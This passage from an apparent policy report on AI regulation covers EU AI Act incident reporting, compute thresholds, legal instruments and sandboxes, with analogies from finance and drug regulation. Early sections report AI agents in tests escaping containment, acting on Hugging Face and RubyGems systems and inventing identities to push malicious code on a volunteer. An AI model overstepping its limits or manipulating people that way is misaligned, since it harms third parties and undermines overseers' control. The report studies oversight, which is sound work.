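Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports this complaint and his call for the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did notify the Office, according to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a French-language Euractiv report from September. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI sent the notice with the blog post or after it. In July, the Office did not yet have the power to compel an answer. Even a developer that reported immediately could not have disclosed the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July. Only the signs from May and June could have given a regulator time to act.

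The law should be clearer about whether OpenAI had to report any of this. Legislators modelled much of the AI Act on product-safety law, in which most duties begin when a company puts a product on the market, because a kettle that explodes in the manufacturer's laboratory endangers no customers. Article 2 of the Act therefore exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The July tests don't clearly fit either category. OpenAI meant them to stay in a closed environment, but the models acted on another company's live systems, and the model that did most of the damage was not on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the same doubt. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch considers the Hugging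 Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

Even where the duty applies, it covers only "serious incidents". The Act's definition lists death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses. Euractiv names two incidents that OpenAI did not report to the Office. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The public learned of this only in September, from independent security researchers. OpenAI says that its agents did harmless tasks there and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

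Incident reports tend to cover the worst events and miss the smaller ones that precede them, which are more useful as warnings. Aviation authorities deal with this by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots and air traffic controllers, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it. A similar scheme for AI would cover something like the alert of 27 June. It would also bring in many trivial reports, which a safety unit of 40 people might struggle to read.

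Public testers have had incidents too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test of seven models. In ten of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the test itself had no monitoring, so the alert came from general security monitoring on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

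AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. The agency had excellent ordinary capability at testing, but its routine had gone out of date. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had added network controls and live monitoring and could resume most testing by 1 October. The repair was fairly quick, but for about two months Britain was less able to detect the most dangerous abilities, while AI incidents were multiplying.

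### Insiders and regular stocktaking

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator things that a company knows but has decided not to report. The AI Office has a confidential channel for them, open to people who work with AI developers. It is meant for people such as an engineer who thought the evaluation should have stopped on 27 June. But the channel depends on somebody seeing the problem, recognising it as one and risking their career to report it. People who have built a test environment may also be the least likely to suspect that it leaks.

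Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Resident staff could see raw alerts and ask questions the same day, instead of waiting for the company to form its own view. Anthropic has separately committed to hosting outside evaluators. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, with mixed results. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from the finance professor David Beim in 2009 found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks and hesitated to press their concerns. Rotating staff regularly might reduce this problem, but people would leave just as they had learned how a company works.

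Martino Lena stresses another limit of access. Much of a model's safety depends on judgements about what counts as harmful, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder, and it relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A resident inspector could read every log and still not recognise that reliance as a decision the regulator might dispute, because the company presents it as a technical matter.

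Regularly comparing many test results can reveal trends that no single result shows. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing, but its estimate of how fast AI was improving at cyber tasks was out of date by February. A yearly report is too slow for such a field, though it can serve as a baseline for later measurements. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to monitor AI agents and intervene when necessary.

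More frequent reports would not be enough either. In March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach, AISI, a government body, published a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed environments meant to contain them, but no rule required anyone to act on it. Financial and drug regulators have struggled for much longer to get data in time and then act on them.

### Share trading after the flash crash

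On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, and some shares in large companies briefly sold for a cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, published their joint explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later. No single record covered the whole market, so their staff first had to combine records from many exchanges and firms.

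The joint report traced the crash to one automated sale of futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the futures market that day by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. The 2010 report had not mentioned his orders, though scholars still dispute how much they contributed to the crash.

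The SEC's quick first remedy was the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which began operating in January 2013. The SEC bought the data feeds that exchanges already sold to traders and hired a trading-technology firm to combine them. MIDAS collects about a billion records a day of orders, changes, cancellations and trades, each timestamped to the millionth of a second. Staff can now examine a turbulent afternoon of trading without requesting data from the exchanges, but they cannot see who placed an order, because the feeds do not contain names.

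The Consolidated Audit Trail was supposed to fill that gap by following every order in shares and options from the customer to the final trade. The SEC proposed it within three weeks of the crash and adopted a rule in July 2012. The rule left the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to design, build and run the system. They took years to agree on a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. Their first contractor missed its deadline, and they replaced it in 2019 with a subsidiary of FINRA. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, and the part that identifies customers was not fully working until 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

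By then the central database cost more than $200 million a year to run, several times the original estimate. Critics also objected to a compulsory record of what every investor buys and sells. The SEC gave up collecting social security numbers in 2020 and exempted individuals' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025, so investigators now get a code for each customer and have to ask the broker for the name. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's scheme for sharing the costs. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges charge brokers the full cost, and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

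The audit trail also leaves out futures, because another agency oversees them. The $4.1 billion sale and Sarao's orders took place in the futures market, so the SEC still could not use the audit trail to reconstruct all of the trading on 6 May 2010.

### Drug safety after Vioxx

Merck began selling its painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo confirmed the danger. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

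At the time, the FDA relied heavily on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects. Such reports work well for rare and striking illnesses but badly for heart attacks, which are so common among older patients that few doctors would think of blaming a painkiller. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug and stayed well.

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people by 2012. A pilot began in 2009, and the full system, Sentinel, opened in 2016. Insurers and hospital groups keep the records on their own computers and convert them into a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute writes one program and sends it to every insurer and hospital group. Each runs it on its own data and returns mostly summary figures, such as how many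 new users of a drug had a stroke within a year. The centre combines the answers, so the FDA does not need a national database of patients.

After approving the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, for example, the FDA received an unusual number of reports of serious bleeding. A query in the pilot system found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the standard drug, and in 2012 the FDA left its advice unchanged. Doctors had probably reported more bleeding because the drug was new and they were watching it. In 2013, by contrast, a Sentinel study found a small added risk of a bowel obstruction in infants after a rotavirus vaccine, and the FDA changed the label.

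The most useful evaluation, published in 2023 by Judith Maro and colleagues, covers 2016 to 2021. In that period, the FDA used Sentinel to examine 133 safety concerns and closed 54 of them with a regulatory decision. It judged Sentinel insufficient in 197 other instances, most often for harm to unborn children, followed by cancers and deaths, which insurers' bills record poorly. Maro and several of her co-authors worked on Sentinel or for the FDA. Their counts show that officials use the system, but not how many of the 54 decisions would have been different, or later, without it.

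Officials also overrule Sentinel's findings. A Sentinel study of the asthma drug montelukast found no increase in psychiatric side effects compared with an alternative treatment. In March 2020 the FDA still gave the drug its strongest warning, partly because many patients had only mild symptoms and could use something else. The study informed a judgement about risks and benefits that no database could have made, so the warning does not show that the system failed.

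### What turns a warning into a decision

Two of these systems got their data without relying on a legal right to it. The SEC bought the feeds for MIDAS on the open market, and insurers supply Sentinel under contract. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which rests on a binding rule, took the longest. An AI oversight body cannot simply copy the two quicker systems, because nobody sells AI developers' internal logs and a company gains little by handing over the record of a test that went wrong. The body needs either a legal right to these records or developers who will keep sharing them voluntarily even when they show problems. The EU has a legal right to data, but it does not clearly cover the tests in which the incidents of 2026 began.

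Sentinel avoided much of the audit trail's trouble by using a shared format. Its partners kept their own records and had to agree only on how to arrange a copy, while the exchanges had to build one giant database and impose it on every broker. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, provides the beginnings of a common format for AI, but developers still choose their own budgets and how to treat refusals. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such choices, and that developers state what they chose at each. The Office could then compare companies without telling them what to choose. The idea is untested, and developers might respond with stock phrases.

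Regulators also need people who can interpret the data. The SEC created an office of quantitative analysts to work with MIDAS, and the FDA pays for epidemiologists at Harvard Pilgrim. When AISI's alarm went off in July, the people who had designed the test were reviewing the agent's actions within minutes. The AI Office could appoint outside experts to do this for a planned evaluation, but they would be less help in the first hours of an incident.

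A set path from signal to decision is the rarest of these conditions, and the lack of one was decisive in both the Vioxx case and the Hugging Face breach. The FDA had worrying trial results four years before Vioxx was withdrawn, and OpenAI had an alert more than three weeks before it understood what was happening. Congress has since given the FDA part of such a path. Before the agency can order a company to run a new safety study, it must find that side-effect reports and Sentinel are not enough to answer the question, so its staff have to consider Sentinel each time.

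AI rules mostly don't specify what new information should lead regulators to change them. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) examined four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four can be changed, but they found none that specified what information should prompt a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it added a use of AI to the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because the field is so unpredictable that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. That is a good reason not to fix the content of a decision in advance, but a weaker reason to leave open who has to make it. An agency could decide in advance that any escape by an AI system from a test environment, harmful or not, must be referred to a named official,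 who must respond in writing within a week but may decide that nothing needs to change.

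## Writing rules that can be changed quickly

The official who gets such a referral may decide that a rule has to change. How long this takes depends largely on the kind of legal text the rule is in. If a law sets a figure, such as a training-compute threshold, only legislators can change it, unless they have given officials that power. Officials can usually act sooner, but the votes, consultations and lawsuits that delay a rule also lead companies and courts to accept it.

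### Six instruments, from guidance to statute

Guidance is a regulator's published view of what the law means. The European Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and published them that July. A code of practice is more detailed. Companies help draft it, then choose whether to sign. Engineers and company representatives write technical standards in private bodies, where national standards organisations vote on them. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

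A delegated act lets the European Commission change details of an EU law without legislators passing a new one. The Commission consults national experts, usually publishes a draft for four weeks of comment, and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this by three more. If neither objects, the act is as binding on companies as the law it amends. Including drafting, even a quick delegated act takes about half a year.

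Congress must pass statutes itself, but it has given American agencies powers to make binding rules. An agency publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. A White House office reviews the most important rules of most agencies, and companies can challenge a rule in court.

| Instrument | Typical time to write or change | How firmly it binds | Who can block it |
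|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3 months to a year | Does not bind courts, though the agency normally follows it | Nobody outside the agency, but courts can disregard it |
| Code of practice | About 10 months | Voluntary, but signing makes it easier to prove compliance | Developers, by refusing to sign |
| Delegated act (EU) | 6 months to a year | Fully | Parliament or Council |
| Agency rule (US) | 1 to 4 years, sometimes more than 10 | Fully, unless a court sets it aside | White House, Congress, courts |
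| Technical standard | 2 to 4 years | Voluntary, but following it counts as evidence of compliance | National standards bodies |
| Statute | 8 months to several years | Most firmly | Either legislative chamber; in the US, also the president |

Technical standards are a poor choice for a regulator that needs to act quickly, because they are voluntary and still take years. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards to accompany the AI Act, and they missed the deadline of April 2025. Delegated acts offer the best combination of speed and legal force, but the Commission can use them only to change what legislators have agreed in advance to let it change.

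### How a compute threshold ages

EU legislators gave the Commission the power to change the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The developer then has extra duties on testing, incidents and security. It can contest the presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

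A common approximation for the computing that goes into training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 37 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to process each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training, a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 was competitive with leading models whose developers had probably used several times as many operations.

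Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would take about 10²⁴ two years later. It would fall far below the threshold without being any less dangerous. The threshold also ignores the computing done when a model is used, although the AI Security Institute's tests showed how much a model can gain from it.

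Growth in computing creates the opposite problem, because models that are no longer unusual also pass a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

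Anthropic has since published evidence that these forecasts may be too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

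The statement matters most in California, whose law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore seem to fall outside the law's definition of a "frontier model", and a developer must publish a safety report only when it releases a model that meets that definition. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, it remains a "frontier developer" with some general duties. A rival that trained only models below the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although Anthropic has not said how much compute it used to train each one.

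The Commission could amend the threshold by delegated act, but no single number solves both problems. Raising it would exempt ordinary models but also more of the efficient, capable ones, while lowering it would cover the efficient models along with many that need no special attention, which a safety unit of 40 people could hardly examine. The Commission has known about both problems since early 2025, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models were probably above the threshold while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Regnier said the threshold should change over time and the Commission should supplement it with measures of capability, but the official text still sets it at 10²⁵.

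In the meantime, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The July 2025 guidelines also specify which computing counts towards a model's total, for example when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another. The Commission could revise them to move a model across the threshold without a delegated act. That would be quick, but companies could reasonably complain that officials were using guidelines to change the law.

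Compute has remained popular with legislators because it makes a convenient legal test. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can check (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A developer can estimate its compute before training, but it learns a model's hacking ability only afterward, and the answer depends on the tester's budget.

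*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using the threshold only as a first filter. Developers would have to notify the regulator of any model above it, and evaluations, rather than the compute figure, would then inform which safeguards they need. An outdated threshold that catches too many models would do less harm under this approach, because it would lead only to some unnecessary notifications. The filter would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to designate individual models.

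Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models gain much of their skill in coding and science. A legal limit based on loss would therefore miss those gains.

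### A code that developers can decline

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of its requirements for general-purpose models to the Code of Practice. Article 55, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent cases. New York's RAISE Act sets a single deadline of 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. New York's legislators would have to amend the statute to change that deadline, whereas the AI Office and the developers could agree to revise the Code.

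Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. They published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline for the Code and three weeks before the duties began to apply. They worked much faster than the standards bodies. Revising one chapter should take less time than writing this first version.

The developers had considerable influence over the result, since a code that nobody signs is of little use. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. A tougher revision could lose more signatories, which gives developers an informal veto that they lack over a delegated act. The Commission can weaken this veto by formally approving the Code and giving it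 general validity across the EU. This would require a further legal act and a vote by the member states, and later revisions could need the same procedure, which would make the Code slower to revise.

### The AI Omnibus

The EU has also shown that it can change a statute quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). This took eight months, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. The Omnibus mainly postponed duties. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI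 system rules*, 2026).

The Commission justified changing the rules by arguing that companies could not reasonably comply while the delayed technical standards were still missing. Legislators had to agree before 2 August, when the old rules would otherwise have applied. Garrigues's *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that publication came "at the very last minute", nine days before that date. A company that had spent the previous year preparing was worse off than one that had counted on a delay.

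The same law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission's November proposal had contained no such ban. Legislators added it after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of these images in the winter of 2025–26. The European Commission's *AI Act* page confirms that the ban applies from December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The harm was easy to understand and few politicians would defend it, which may explain the speed better than any feature of the procedure.

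The Omnibus made the rules for AI in machinery faster to change. Machines no longer fall directly under the AI Act, and the Commission can instead add safety requirements for the AI in them by delegated act (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This could strengthen or weaken the rules, depending on how the Commission uses the power. A regulator that can raise a requirement in six months can lower it just as quickly, and companies that want it lowered will lobby for that.

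### Whether procedure is what slows agencies down

The evidence does not clearly support the usual explanation for slow American rules, that Congress and successive presidents have added too many steps. In *Federal Rulemaking* (GAO, 2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, followed 16 rules at four agencies. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. They averaged about one year at the SEC, three at the transport department, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency, and seven at the FDA. One FDA rule, on drug labels for doctors, took nearly 14 years.

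GAO notes that its sample of 16 rules cannot represent the whole government. But about three-fifths of the time in the sample passed before the agencies published a proposal for public consultation, while they were collecting evidence, drafting and getting approval from their own managers. The White House office reviewed 12 of the 16 rules, and ten changed as a result, including five in which the text of the rule itself changed. It did not review the SEC's rules, which may be one reason they were so quick. GAO also found that whether a rule was major did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took, since some minor rules took as long as major ones.

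Other counts differ because they cover different rules and measure from different starting points. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, found that rules with a large economic effect took 3.4 years in 2015 and 3.8 in 2016, compared with an average of 2.4. *What Regulatory Ossification*, by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a median of only 13 months and concludes that long delays are a problem at certain agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued just four rules in the period studied, which took a decade on average. Its rules almost always provoke strong opposition from industry, as a demanding rule on frontier AI would.

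In 2010, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin tested the usual explanation, that required procedural steps slow agencies down. Using the government's twice-yearly lists of planned rules from 1983 to 2006, they compared rules that had to go through extra steps, such as an analysis of the effects on small businesses, with rules that did not. They found little sign that the steps seriously held agencies back, and some steps were associated with faster completion.

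Their result does not mean that paperwork saves time, because managers may push important rules along, and important rules tend to face more steps. Bias can also make extra steps look slower than they are. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that American rules with an extra early round of consultation take over four years on average, but that agencies may choose the extra round because those rules are unusually difficult. Lists of planned rules also leave out those that officials never attempted because the process looked hopeless. The law professor Richard Pierce objected to a companion study by the Yackees on the grounds that most rules are too minor to meet the worst obstacles.

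The findings still suggest that an AI regulator should look at its own drafting before asking legislators to cut consultation. At the time of GAO's study, only the transport department could show that it routinely recorded how long each stage of a rule took. One of its officials said such data were critical for redesigning the process. Without these records, which are inexpensive to keep, an agency can't tell whether its rules are waiting for lawyers, economists or a director's signature.

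Agencies can also skip the proposal stage when they have good cause. GAO estimated from a sample of 1,338 final rules that agencies did this for about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010. Skipping the stage saves months, but the agency loses the chance to hear about mistakes before the rule takes effect, and courts may ask whether the emergency was real.

### Approving changes before they happen

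The FDA has found a way to save time without rewriting any rule. Companies that make medical software with AI want to retrain it as they collect more data, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews future updates together with the original product. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan would work as follows:

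1. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It might want to retrain the software to miss fewer small collapses, and to make it work with two more brands of X-ray machine.
2. It sets out how it will make and test each change. The plan states where new images will come from, how the company will keep test images out of the training data, what scores a new version must reach, and how users will learn about the update.
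3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Retraining on images from large hospitals, for instance, could make the software worse for patients at small ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application. If it authorises the product, the company can release updates that follow the plan without applying again, as long as it keeps records of the tests.

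The plan covers only the changes it describes. If a retrained version misses its target score, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect pneumonia as well, that is a new intended use and the company must apply again. The FDA also expects the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so a promise to "improve performance over time" would not be enough. The company runs the tests itself, and the FDA might not see the records until it inspects the company.

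The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance in December 2024. The fast procedure therefore took more than five years to build, although the agency authorised some products with such plans during that time.

A developer of a general-purpose model would struggle with the first step, because it often learns what a new version can do only by testing it, and because the model has no single intended use to set the plan's limits. A narrower plan could still work. A regulator might approve a model together with a range of later fine-tuning, provided that scores on agreed tests of hacking and biological knowledge, run on an agreed token budget, rose by no more than a set amount. Any larger rise would require a new review. No AI oversight body has tried this, and it would work only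 if outsiders could repeat the tests.

### Net neutrality and the limits of old statutes

When legislators have given a regulator no clear power, it may try to read one into an old law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, did this with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites. The Communications Act distinguishes "telecommunications services", which the FCC can regulate much like telephone companies, from more lightly regulated "information services". Congress wrote these definitions in 1996, when most internet users dialled in over a telephone line, and broadband arguably fits both.

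In February 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules. In December 2017 a Republican majority reversed the classification and repealed most of the rules. In April 2024 a new Democratic majority reversed the 2017 decision. Each vote was three to two along party lines. The changes took about nine, seven and six months from proposal to final vote, which was very fast compared with the rules in GAO's sample. The FCC, like the SEC, did not have to send its rules to the White House for review.

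The FCC's quick rule changes did not last. In ten years, internet providers faced three decisions, each reversing the one before, although the relevant words of the statute had not changed. Courts upheld the 2015 decision and most of the 2017 one because both were reasonable readings of an unclear law. The 2024 rules never took effect. A federal appeals court suspended them that summer, and on 2 January 2025 held that broadband is an information service and that the FCC had no power to impose the rules.

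The court could decide the question for itself because of the Supreme Court's June 2024 judgment in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since the *Chevron* case in 1984, American courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still consider the agency's view but need not accept it.

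An American agency that wants to apply an old law, such as one on consumer products, to AI agents now has to convince a judge that its reading of the law is the best one, not merely a possible one. That makes improvisation riskier. It may also prevent another series of reversals, because once a court has settled what a law means, the next administration can't simply adopt the opposite reading. But a mistaken or outdated reading is also harder to correct without Congress.

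Congress can still give agencies room to adapt after the judgment. The Court accepted that a statute can expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, for example by telling it to set whatever limit is "appropriate". Judges then mainly check that the agency stays within that authority and reasons properly. In European law, Article 51 of the AI Act similarly sets the threshold and instructs the Commission to keep it up to date. A regulator with such a clause can move quickly and expect its decision to survive, while the FCC had to defend its basic authority each time.

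California's legislators have moved away from this model. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have let a state agency reset the thresholds by regulation, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. An early version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the technology department, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The state therefore still needs a new statute to correct the threshold, even if a yearly review finds that it is wrong.

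### Fast change and legal certainty

Companies object that they can't plan if rules keep changing. A developer may commit billions of dollars to a training run months before it releases the model, and a small company may hire lawyers to comply with a duty that later disappears. These concerns have some basis. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expected early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years. Eight days after that paper was published, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented proposals for compulsory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. The proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, so keeping the old rules just for stability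 would have been hard to defend.

A law can make rule changes more predictable by setting when they may happen. SB 53 requires the technology department to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, so developers know when to expect a proposal and can argue their case beforehand. But new evidence can appear after comments close. The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026, and Anthropic disclosed its training compute six months later, four weeks before the report was due. The department can still use the figures, because the law calls for "recent evidence". If it waits for the next round of comments, the correction will come at least a year late.

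Legislators can also agree in advance on a trigger, an event that brings a new duty into force or starts a review. Under the Commission's original Omnibus proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by a final date even if they were not. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. Under the original proposal, companies knew what would start the duties but not when, and the date matters more for planning a budget. Triggers suit emergencies better. A developer can accept that a certain test result will bring stricter controls, because it can run the test itself and anticipate the result.

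A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This prevents an outdated rule from surviving through neglect, but renewal can become a formality. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry is also dangerous for a safety rule, because a distracted or divided legislature could abolish it by doing nothing. The AI Act guards against this for the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

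SB 1047 applied the same idea to the threshold. If the state agency had not adopted new figures by January 2027, the original ones would have stayed in force until it did. Developers would always have known which figures applied, even if the agency was late.

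## Trying out rules in sandboxes and experiments

Officials who can change a rule quickly still need to know whether the new version works better than the old one. They can first test it on a small scale in a regulatory experiment, applying it to some firms or products but not to others and comparing what happens. People often confuse these experiments with regulatory sandboxes, which test products rather than rules. In a sandbox, a firm tries a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed.

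Suppose several banks want AI agents to make payments for their customers. In a sandbox, one bank could let its agent pay the bills of a few hundred volunteers while the regulator watched. The bank would learn whether the agent was reliable and complied with the rules. In an experiment, the regulator might require human approval for payments above £100 at half the banks and above £1,000 at the other half, then compare the losses from fraud. Only the experiment would help the regulator decide where to set the limit.

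### How the FCA's sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. To be accepted, a firm must have a genuinely innovative product that falls within the FCA's remit and benefits consumers, and it must be ready to test the product and need support. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm that is ready should have a test plan with clear success criteria and enough safeguards to protect customers. By 2024 the FCA had accepted 195 firms from more than 630 applications, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2024).

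The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the stages:

| Stage | Usual time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 2 to 3 weeks | Staff turn away applications that do not meet the criteria |
| Full assessment | 8 to 12 weeks | A panel of senior FCA staff accepts or rejects the firm |
| Preparation | About 4 weeks | The firm plans the test with its own case officer |
| Test | About 6 months | The firm offers the product to customers within agreed limits |
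| Report | Up to 3 months | The firm reports its results and leaves the sandbox |

The sandbox does not exempt firms from the law. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* explains that a firm must obtain authorisation before carrying out a regulated activity. The FCA restricts this authorisation to the agreed test, and a firm whose test succeeds can apply to have the restrictions lifted. If every stage takes its full time, the final report arrives more than a year after the application, and later still if the firm had to wait for authorisation. That may be soon enough for a new kind of savings account, but an AI developer could replace its model several times in that time.

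### Whom the sandbox helps

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, tested whether the FCA's sandbox helps firms raise money. Using data from 2014 to 2019, they compared British financial technology companies that entered the sandbox with similar ones that did not. Firms entered at different dates, so the researchers could check whether each firm's funding rose after its own entry. They found that after entering, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. These firms were also more likely to survive and patented more.

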